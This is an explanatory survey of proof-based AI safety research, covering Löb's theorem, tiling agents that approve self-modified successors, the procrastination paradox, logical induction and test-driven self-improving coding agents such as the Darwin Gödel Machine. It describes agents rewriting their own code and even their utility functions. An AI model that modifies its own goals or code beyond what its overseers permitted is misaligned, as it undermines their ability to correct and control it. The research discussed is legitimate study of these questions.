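# Proof-based research on AI agents after the turn to learning theory

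## Background: formal proof, Löb's theorem and the turn to learning theory

Proof-based research on AI agents is a branch of AI safety theory that uses formal proof, which a machine can check line by line, to describe how an agent reasons or to limit what it may do. In the early 2010s a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, modelled advanced agents as systems that act on what they can prove, including what they can prove about themselves. From about 2016 most of that community turned to theories of learning and uncertainty. Formal proof remained in use elsewhere, in the study of programs that read each other's code and in proposals to accept an AI system's output only if it comes with a proof of its safety. Other researchers would drop the demand for proof and rely on tests.

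Almost every argument in the field relies on a few results that logicians proved between 1931 and 1955, especially Löb's theorem.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system consists of a fixed language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly.

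The standard formal system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how these behave. The rest come from the induction scheme, which gives one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

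PA is only about numbers, but it can express claims about programs and proofs through a coding device that Kurt Gödel used in his 1931 paper. The first step, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is to give each symbol of the language a number. A sequence of numbers can then be encoded as a single number using elementary number theory. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula "0=0" is the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be stored as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it also has a code number, as do the text of a program and the step-by-step record of its run. "Program p halts on input x with output y" can therefore be written as a statement of arithmetic, and PA proves every true statement of that form.

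Since checking a proof is a computation, there is also an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a PA proof of the formula coded by the second. The sentence "some number codes a proof of φ" is written □φ, where □ is the provability operator. The subscript in □ₖφ restricts it to proofs of length at most k. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes "PA ⊢ φ" from "□φ", which beginners tend to confuse. The first is a claim that people make about PA from outside, that a proof of φ exists. The second is a sentence inside PA, which can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. If a proof of φ exists, PA also proves □φ, because the proof can be checked within PA. If no proof of φ exists, PA may well be unable to prove that none does, because that is a claim about infinitely many numbers.

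Coding also makes self-reference possible. For any property that a formula of PA can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code number of D has that property". This result is called the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma gives only a provable equivalence in truth value, not sameness of meaning, although D is commonly described as talking about itself. Everything below needs only the equivalence.

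A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. PA cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence, because arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth (a theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski). But for each sentence φ, PA can express the instance □φ → φ, which means that if φ has a proof in PA, then φ. Almost no mathematician doubts any of these instances.

### Checking a proof and finding one

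A program checks a proof by testing each line in order against the axioms and rules. The work grows modestly with the length of the proof, and it makes no difference who found the proof or how.

A program can search for a proof of φ by listing all proofs in order until it reaches one that ends in φ. It will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. If PA is consistent, no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. Suppose a program T could. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "T outputs no on D". If T outputs no on D, PA can prove that it does, so PA proves D and T is wrong. If T outputs yes, then PA proves D, but PA also proves that T outputs yes and so refutes D, which makes PA inconsistent.

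Limiting the length of a proof makes the search for it finite, but the search can still be extremely long. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, strings of 100 symbols, and no known general method avoids this kind of growth. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weak checker can vet the work of a far stronger prover, which is an argument for using proofs to supervise AI. But an agent that must find a proof before each of its decisions has to do the harder task itself.

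### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is provably equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result. In the form in which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state it, the theorem covers any formal system that includes PA. For PA itself it reads:

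> If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof needs three facts about □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions:

- (a) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

Condition (b) allows ordinary "if A then B; A; so B" reasoning inside the box, and (c) is fact (a) as PA itself can prove it. Now assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that amounts to "if ψ is provable, then φ":

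1. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 3, since (c) gives □□ψ whenever □ψ holds.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. PA ⊢ ψ, because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ, from line 6 by (a).
8. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption does its work only at line 5. Everything before that holds for any φ whatever.

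The converse is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves any conditional whose conclusion is φ. So PA can prove instances of its own soundness for exactly the sentences it can already prove, where they are of no use. For example, a mathematician will readily accept that if PA proves the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), then the conjecture is true. But PA can prove that conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

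Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction such as 0=1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ then means "PA does not prove a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that sentence, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. For example, suppose we add to PA the axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is also consistent. But the axiom is then false, so the enlarged system is unsound. An agent that reasoned in it would be wrong about what PA can prove, even though it would never contradict itself.

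These theorems rule out a proof of PA's consistency in PA, but other systems can prove it. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936 using a stronger form of induction. The system that Barasz and colleagues call PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves it in one step but cannot prove its own consistency. The theorems also depend on conditions (a) to (c), so what a system can prove about itself depends on how "provable" is written in the language of arithmetic. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a provability predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent system, this predicate picks out the same theorems as the usual one, but the system can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense.

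Löb's theorem prevents an AI agent from proving that everything its own formal system proves is true. The agent therefore cannot simply trust a successor that uses an equally strong system, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. But the theorem can also help agents cooperate. FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and the theorem lets two copies of FairBot find these proofs about each other.

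Results of the second sort are easier to work out than one might expect, given that PA is undecidable. The valid principles built only from □ and the ordinary connectives ("and", "not", "if") form a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols, □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove, in those terms, about its own provability. GL is decidable, so a program can settle any question stated in its language.

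### Three uses of logic in work on AI

An agent can use logic as its own way of thinking, searching its formal system for proofs of sentences like "if I take this action, the goal is reached" and acting on what it finds. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section each on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical claims not yet settled) and Vingean reflection (reasoning about an agent too clever for one to predict its particular moves). An agent that thinks by proof must do all the computation the search requires, and Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle as soon as it reasons about itself or a successor built like it.

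A theorist may instead use logic to model agents that inspect each other. Barasz and colleagues represent each player in a game as an arithmetical formula with one blank, which they fill with the code number of the opponent. The player cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false. Provability stands in for whatever one program can learn from another's source code. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would often be very inefficient as actual programs. They prove their theorems with no limit on proof length, because exact bounds make the proofs untidy, and rely on bounded versions of Löb's theorem to extend the results to programs that halt. The value of the model therefore depends on how large those bounds are.

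People can also use logic to check a system from outside, even if the system's inner workings have nothing to do with logic. Levine sketches a tool that takes some hypotheses and a proposed inequality and must return either a machine-checkable formal proof or "unknown". Its users do not need to understand or trust the tool, but they do need to trust the checker and the formal system. Because that trust comes from outside, the formal system does not have to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The tool could still fail in other ways. For example, Levine imagines it correctly proving a statement weaker than the one the mathematician had in mind.

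### The learning-theoretic turn

An agent that relies only on proof has no way to judge a sentence it has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory does not solve this problem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1+1=2, and the laws of probability make whatever follows from a statement at least as probable as the statement. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Their solution, which MIRI released in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*, treats beliefs as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence, which pays one dollar if the sentence is true, while a theorem prover keeps adding to the stock of proved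 sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible gains, judged by what the prover has established so far, grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit, and the main theorem is that computable logical inductors exist. Among other things, this condition makes prices converge, because a price that swung forever would let a trader buy low and sell high without end. The reasoner also comes to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, a kind of self-trust that avoids the paradoxes of self-reference because the beliefs are probabilities.

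These guarantees are mostly about the long run, and MIRI described the algorithm as computable but inefficient, so the result offered a new standard for reasoners rather than a practical program. Attention then moved to agents that learn. Vanessa Kosoy first described her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and surveyed its progress in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. This work judges an agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses, compared with the best available policy, because it had to learn its environment instead of knowing it from the start. A commenter defending the approach under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* argues that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can be called reasonable only if its regret, averaged over some natural prior distribution of environments, vanishes in the limit. Theorems are as central as they were before, but the researcher now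 proves them about an agent that predicts and adapts and need not prove anything. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are more open problems ready for work than researchers to take them up.

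## The case for agents that trust their successors by proof, and how the work thinned out

Before the turn to learning, the group around MIRI spent several years studying how an agent can be sure that a more capable version of itself will pursue the same goal. An agent that rewrites its own code faces this question at every rewrite. It cannot predict everything the new version will do, because an agent able to do that would already be as capable as the new version. This is the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The explainer *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win and would do so effectively. Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about systems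 much like oneself.

Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, does not respect the principle, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In the textbook version, the agent calculates backwards from the last decision, so it has to work out what it would do in every later situation before it can evaluate its first move.

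Proof is a natural alternative because a single proof can cover every action a successor might take without listing them, and because source code is a formal object, so proofs about it can be exact. Proof also remains reliable over many rewrites. If each of a thousand rewrites carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63 per cent. Valid proofs add no such risk, as long as their axioms are true and describe the system correctly.

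Fallenstein and Soares conceded in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they expected a self-improving AI to use some form of logic whenever it wanted very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. They also expected the difficulties they found in proof-based agents to appear in other kinds of agent. The 2015 abstract more modestly calls proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour on proof alone.

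### How Löb's theorem blocks an equal successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff set out the central difficulty in a 2013 draft paper. They modelled self-modification with tiling agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, participants in MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 helped refine the work.

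Fallenstein and Soares argued for a design they call a suggester-verifier. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. After each observation, the suggester may propose an action, together with a proof in a formal system T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it follows the fallback. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that such an agent does at least as well as its fallback, however strange its suggester.

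Now suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, which has a better suggester but the same system T and a fallback at least as good as the parent's. Write Good(o, a) for "after observation o, action a is at least as good as the successor's fallback". The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. By inspecting the successor's code, T proves that after any observation o the successor either follows its fallback or takes some action a for which □Good(o, a) holds.
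2. If the successor follows its fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If it takes some other action a, then Good(o, a) has a proof, so Good(o, a) is true.
4. Either way the successor does at least as well as its fallback, which is at least as good as the parent's. The replacement is therefore acceptable.

Step 3 fails. The parent does not know which action the successor will choose, so T must prove □Good(o, a) → Good(o, a) for every observation and every action. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only where it already proves Good(o, a). T would therefore have to prove that every available action, including the most destructive, is at least as good as the fallback, which would mean that no policy is worse than the fallback.

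This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent cannot use its designers' argument for building it, because that argument relied on their belief that T is sound. The agent lacks a general argument even for continuing to run in its present form, since leaving the code alone is an action like any other in this model.

Löb's theorem blocks only one general argument, and agents that share a formal system can sometimes trust each other by another route. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a chain of agents, each of which may continue, quit or explode. Continuing is best for each agent as long as no later agent explodes. Every agent has a list of actions paired with utilities, ordered from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that PA proves will reach its paired utility. If the next agent first searches for a proof about exploding, the present agent needs to know that this search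 will fail. But an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that exploding reaches the paired utility, and the next agent would explode. Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove that the next agent will not explode, so the present agent quits if quitting would reach any utility on its list. The result is different if every agent first searches for a proof about continuing. If PA proves that all the agents continue, their first searches succeed and they all continue. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they all continue, and the chain never ends. Whether the agents trust each other depends on the order in which they search, and the post concludes that arguments of this kind are not a robust foundation for self-trust.

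### Chains of formal systems

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that after seven such rewrites the successor reasons in T₀ and can no longer use this argument. Even if the chain starts at an infinite ordinal (one of the numbers set theorists use to count past all the finite ones), it must stop after finitely many steps, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

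So researchers looked for a chain that runs the other way, in which T₀ proves the soundness of T₁, T₁ proves that of T₂, and so on without end. The naive version is inconsistent. Every theory in the chain has the same form, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

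Herreshoff's repair, known as Marcello's waterfall, adds a condition to each axiom. The axiom in Tₙ is that Tₙ₊₁ is sound if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger system, such as the set theory ZF if the base system is PA. PA can check this condition by computation for any particular n, so every agent in the chain can use its axiom. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, so T₀ can no longer raise the indices of its proofs safely. The chain is consistent and never runs out. However, T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, which amounts to proving that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that reasoned in T₀ would be committed to this conclusion, which hardly any mathematician would accept.

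### The procrastination paradox

Trusting successors this much leads to bad decisions as well as the false belief about ZF. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not mind when. At each step, it can press the button or leave it for the next version of itself. The agent at step n reasons in Tₙ. It waits if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

Tₙ proves that some agent after step n will press the button. The next agent will either press or wait. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ has proved that a still later agent will press, and since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, one will. With this proof, the agent at step n can wait, and it does. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

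Each theory in the chain has proved a falsehood, and the same is true of any such chain. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop that December, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is a structure that satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model somebody does press the button, but at a time step that no amount of waiting will reach, so the theories are unsound even though they may be consistent.

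Fallenstein and Soares stress that the informal argument uses hardly any logic and needs only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. A 2013 system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, is subject to the paradox in almost the same way. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC avoids the paradox because it cannot show that its successor's reasoning is sound, so it presses the button itself. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects this agent, and a satisfactory solution would have to remove the obstacle and still prevent the paradox.

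### Two constructions that avoid both difficulties

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also describes parametric polymorphism, a construction in which parent and child use the same theory. The construction adds a symbol κ to the theory's language, which stands for an unspecified natural number. It also adds axioms stating that if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

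Induction shows that the axioms are true however large κ is. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If the theory is true when κ is n, then everything it proves holds for n, which is all the axioms require when κ is n + 1. Goals take the form "the world stays safe for κ steps". When the child proves an action safe for κ steps from its own time, the parent may conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 of them, but the step between parent and child makes up the difference. Putting off pressing the button does not work, because the agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, which would leave no time for anyone else to press it.

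It is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. Researchers outside the system know that κ can be as large as they like, so they can see that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agent's trust in its successors depends on κ, but the agent knows nothing about κ.

The other construction returns to chains, but each theory trusts the next only on certain statements. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one right about every statement of the form "for all ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computation can settle ψ(ℓ) for each ℓ. For example, ψ(ℓ) could be "the AI does not destroy the world at any time up to ℓ". Knowing that a theory is consistent is enough to trust it on such statements. If the theory proved the general statement and ψ(ℓ) were false for some ℓ, a computation would show this, and the theory could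 prove that too and so contradict itself. The construction is therefore called the consistency waterfall. The procrastination paradox requires trust in a different kind of statement, namely that somebody presses the button at some later time.

Fallenstein and Soares show that even this limited trust can let an agent approve an unlimited series of rewrites. Suppose the agent discounts the future, so that the total weight of all later rewards is finite. The claim that one action yields at least as much discounted utility as another compares two infinite sums, but it can be restated as a claim about all finite horizons. For any pair of horizons, one for each action, the first action's utility up to its horizon, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the second action's utility up to its own. If the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable rational numbers, the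 restated claim has the permitted form.

### What remained unsatisfying

After a summer workshop at MIRI, one participant wrote *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a list that reviews these results. It calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", although they solve both of the problems under consideration at the time. Because the solutions did so, the participants found it hard to say what was wrong with them and devised harder tests.

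In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it down because its memory is nearly full. A week later it finds φ in the notebook. It can infer that it once proved φ, which gives it □φ, but for the usual reason it cannot infer φ from □φ, so it has to prove the theorem again. The mathematician Nik Weaver solved this problem by proposing that an agent should be willing to act on φ, □φ, □□φ and so on as if they were the same, without ever inferring one from another.

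Weaver's proposal does not deal with the imitation problem, where an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself take some action in the same situation. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could save work by copying the action. But the proposal requires it to know how many boxes stand in front of the copy's conclusion, which it cannot learn by watching. An agent built on polymorphism also fails, because it trusts copies about later decisions but not about the one it is making now. A commenter replied that it ought to fail. If being told "you are about to do this" counted as evidence that the action was safe, an outsider could talk the agent into anything, so some version of the agent must have checked the action itself. The list's author then specified that the copy had made its decision without imitating anyone.

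Another test is whether an agent can trust an unmodified version of itself. Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would shut themselves down, because they cannot prove that they will remain safe. Waterfall agents can avoid this by handing over to a slightly modified child, but they would do so every time they examined their own code. Agents that use polymorphism pass, although Yudkowsky objected that they do so only on a technicality, because they trust their future selves just for being in the future.

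These tests weaken the case for proof-based self-trust in a different way from the original obstacle. Logicians had found ways for an agent to approve an endless series of successors, but the resulting agents were unable to use their own notes or had to keep rewriting themselves, which nobody would want in a working system.

### The dated record

Most of the results above date from between the November 2012 workshop and the end of 2014. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), written in May 2014, the same month as Soares's paper with Fallenstein, extended their proof to agents that sit inside a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It also relaxed the assumption that the parent is certain to build the successor it intends, so the result allows for hardware failures or interference by other agents. The parent still has to prove that the child's formal system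 is sound, so the Löbian obstacle remains. The January 2015 report was mainly a review of existing work. One comment on the list of open problems reads, in full, "Seems like this discussion is dead..", though a remark about one forum thread is weak evidence about the research programme.

None of these documents announces an end to the work, but the participants did see gaps in it. Fallenstein and Soares never expected real agents to run on proof alone. According to the open-problems list, Vingean reflection needed to leave pure logic and take on more complicated decision problems. The list also expresses hope for progress with probabilistic reasoning.

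The probabilistic alternative dates from the same time as the tiling draft. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented Christiano's system as a new fundamental approach to the Löb problem, and in April 2013 Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In 2016, logical induction gave researchers interested in self-trust a much more developed probabilistic theory.

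People continued to discuss the older problem. In March 2019 the Future of Life Institute published *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview with Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind. A later forum post, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, argues that the obstacle disappears once an agent has a mapping from its formal language to what the language is about. A commenter objected that the original proofs would still hold for an agent with such a mapping, unless the mapping also changed how the agent reasons or when it acts. Neither the interview nor the post added a new construction to those of 2013 and 2014.

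### Tiling without proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to the question in March 2025 with new tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They say they changed method because Löb's theorem had created "serious obstacles" for logical agents, and because Armstrong's remark had suggested a way out but had not led to a positive result. Their agents maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory instead of looking for proofs before they act. This theory tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew which situation it would face.

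One version of the theory chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. It is easy to show that an agent of this sort has no reason to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because everything happens in one decision and there is no successor to trust. Their more interesting theorem concerns an agent that makes each choice separately. Suppose it could now rewrite itself so as to force a particular action in some later situation. The argument that it gains nothing by this goes roughly as follows:

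1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as behaving normally now and happening to take the same action later. This assumes that the world rewards what agents do and not how they arrive at it.
2. That combination of present and later action is worth no more than the best combination available.
3. The agent knows the rule by which it will choose later, and expects that choice to be as good as the later half of the best combination.
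4. So it does at least as well by leaving itself alone.

The agent need not know which action it will later choose, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle in form. Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 comes close to breaking it. That step requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its later choice, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They also assume that a rewrite changes only one later choice, and they describe their results as sketches. They want to make the agent more realistic by basing it on logical induction, but Demski and Martín Soto's earlier attempt to fit updateless decisions into that framework did not yield a tiling theorem.

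A logical inductor still relies on a theorem prover, but an agent no longer needs a proof before it can act. This evidence suggests that researchers largely stopped working on self-trust by proof after 2015 but continued to work on self-trust by other means.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a more recent manuscript, tries to remove the assumption behind step 3. It shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then its preference for rewriting itself is at most ε. It then proves that, for an agent that learns from experience, the average of these errors over time tends to zero if either the agent's choices in different situations are suitably independent or the agent explores its options thoroughly enough to find the best ones.

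This guarantee is weaker than the one the logicians wanted. An average can tend to zero while the agent keeps making mistakes at longer and longer intervals, and one bad rewrite may destroy the goal. Learning also helps little with the rewrites that matter most. As Demski and colleagues note, an agent cannot learn how good it is to change itself permanently, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

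## The case for testing self-modifications instead of proving them

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a proof-guided program, the Gödel machine, a decade before MIRI's tiling agents. No practical version followed, and in 2025 another group reused the name for a system that relies on test scores instead of proofs. They argue that hardly any useful change to a modern AI system can be proved beneficial, so an agent that waits for a proof will not improve.

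### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the memory held at the start (including the machine's own program), what each action costs, and whatever the designers know about how the environment responds. Further axioms supply arithmetic and probability theory. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. The last axioms define the utility u, which is typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

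> u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time t, T the last moment of the machine's life, and E the expected value.

The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof. Its instructions can extend a proof only by an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in. The machine switches to the new program when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

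> u(state at time t, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t, with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the new program takes over at time t; otherwise the old one keeps running. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. The proof need not calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version, whatever the exact rewards.

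If the switchbit stays at 0, the old program keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better must therefore take those later rewrites into account. Schmidhuber concludes from this that every switch is "globally optimal". The same proof also covers all the changes the new program might later make to itself. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old function.

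The theorem shows only that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else, given the utility function, axioms and searcher the machine started with. This kind of optimality is narrower than the name suggests, because the new program may not be the best possible. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the switch is certain to be beneficial only if they are sound. Finally, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle because it has to judge the value of its own future proofs.

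The search is one reason no practical version appeared. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. It gives each program w a prior probability P(w), which shrinks with the program's length, and divides its time among the programs in proportion to P(w). If w would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most about f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on how hard the theorem is, so big-O notation omits it. But in a language with 20 instructions, a program of 50 instructions has a factor of 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would prove improvements to its own searcher early on. He ends his paper by asking which useful theorems one should add as axioms so that the searcher need not prove them.

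The axioms are another difficulty. A Gödel machine can reason about chance, so an uncertain world does not rule it out in principle. But Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that it is hard to get a suitable model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. Even with a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, whether it helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and nobody has axioms describing these effects.

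Schmidhuber had used testing in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not been followed by faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method could only measure how useful past changes had been.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025; published at ICLR 2026) returned to testing with much stronger tools. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code. It consists of a large language model and a Python program that gives the model prompts, tools and a workflow. Only the Python program changes, because training new language models would have cost too much.

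The first agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. All its viable descendants go into an archive. Each of 80 iterations produces one new agent, in these steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).
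2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request in its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the benchmark SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts a further 140.
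5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

The weights spread the search across more agents. A childless agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solves 20 per cent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to become parents.

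Unlike a Gödel machine, which would never adopt a change that it expected to make things worse, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker variants because a change that lowers performance now may make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Zhang and colleagues used a version whose problems people had checked could be solved. The agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. These 2025 results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve the SWE-bench tasks and o3-mini to solve the Polyglot ones. At the time, Zhang and colleagues' best agent scored about the same on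 SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results had been independently reproduced, and lower than the leading closed-source agents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When each agent could build only on the latest working version, with no archive, the score reached 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0 per cent on the Polyglot sample. Always choosing the best agent as parent gave 39.7 and 30.0 per cent. When the system kept the archive but the original agent made all the edits, the scores were 39.0 and 28.0 per cent. So most of the gain was possible without agents becoming better at modifying agents, although this did add something. About 51 per cent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made all the edits.

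One SWE-bench run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000, so the comparisons are not at equal spending. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got stable results, with a mean of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3, but they report no repeats on SWE-bench, which is more expensive.

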